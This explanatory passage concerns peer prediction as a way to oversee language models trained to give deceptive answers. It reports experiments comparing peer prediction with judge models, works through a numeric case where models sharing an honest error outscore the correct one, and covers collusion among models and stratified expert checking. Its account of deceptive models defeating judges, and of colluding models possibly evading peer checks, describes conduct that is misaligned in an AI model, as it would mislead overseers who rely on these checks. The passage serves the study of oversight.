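The main experiment began by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training on peer prediction scores recovered most of the loss, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts worked less well. In separate tests, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

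These results are impressive for an overseer with no answer key, but the researchers needed one to measure accuracy, and they took most of their questions from standard benchmarks. Honest models often agree on such questions because they have learned the same correct facts, but they may agree on obscure subjects because they share a mistake, as judge models sometimes do.

Suppose three models have read a website that wrongly dates the mill fire to 1887, and a fourth has read the newspaper report from 1891. The predictor gives a 50 percent chance that any other model will answer 1887. Seeing one model answer 1887 raises this to 80 percent, so that model scores about 0.47 each time it helps to predict one of the other two. Seeing the answer 1891 lowers the chance from 50 to 40 percent, so the fourth model, the only one that is right, gets the lowest score, about −0.22 each time.

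This case doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about honesty rather than truth, and the three models honestly report what they learned. The theorem also assumes that the predictor is right about how the answers are related, and a weak predictor may be wrong about that on an obscure subject.

Deliberate coordination between models is a further risk. The theorems cover one model deceiving on its own, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research. Models from the same developer might not need to communicate, since similar training could lead them to the same false answer.

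An overseer can still use these checks to decide where to send experts. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 uncovered answers contradict the model's other answers, and 320 of those are wrong. The other 1,600 are consistent, but 280 of them are wrong. If experts checked only the contradictory answers, they would report a failure rate of 80 percent, which is verification bias in the opposite direction. If they instead checked a random 60 of the contradictory answers and a random 240 of the consistent ones, and weighted the results by group size, their estimate would be close to the true 30 percent. Its standard error would be about 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of 300 answers.
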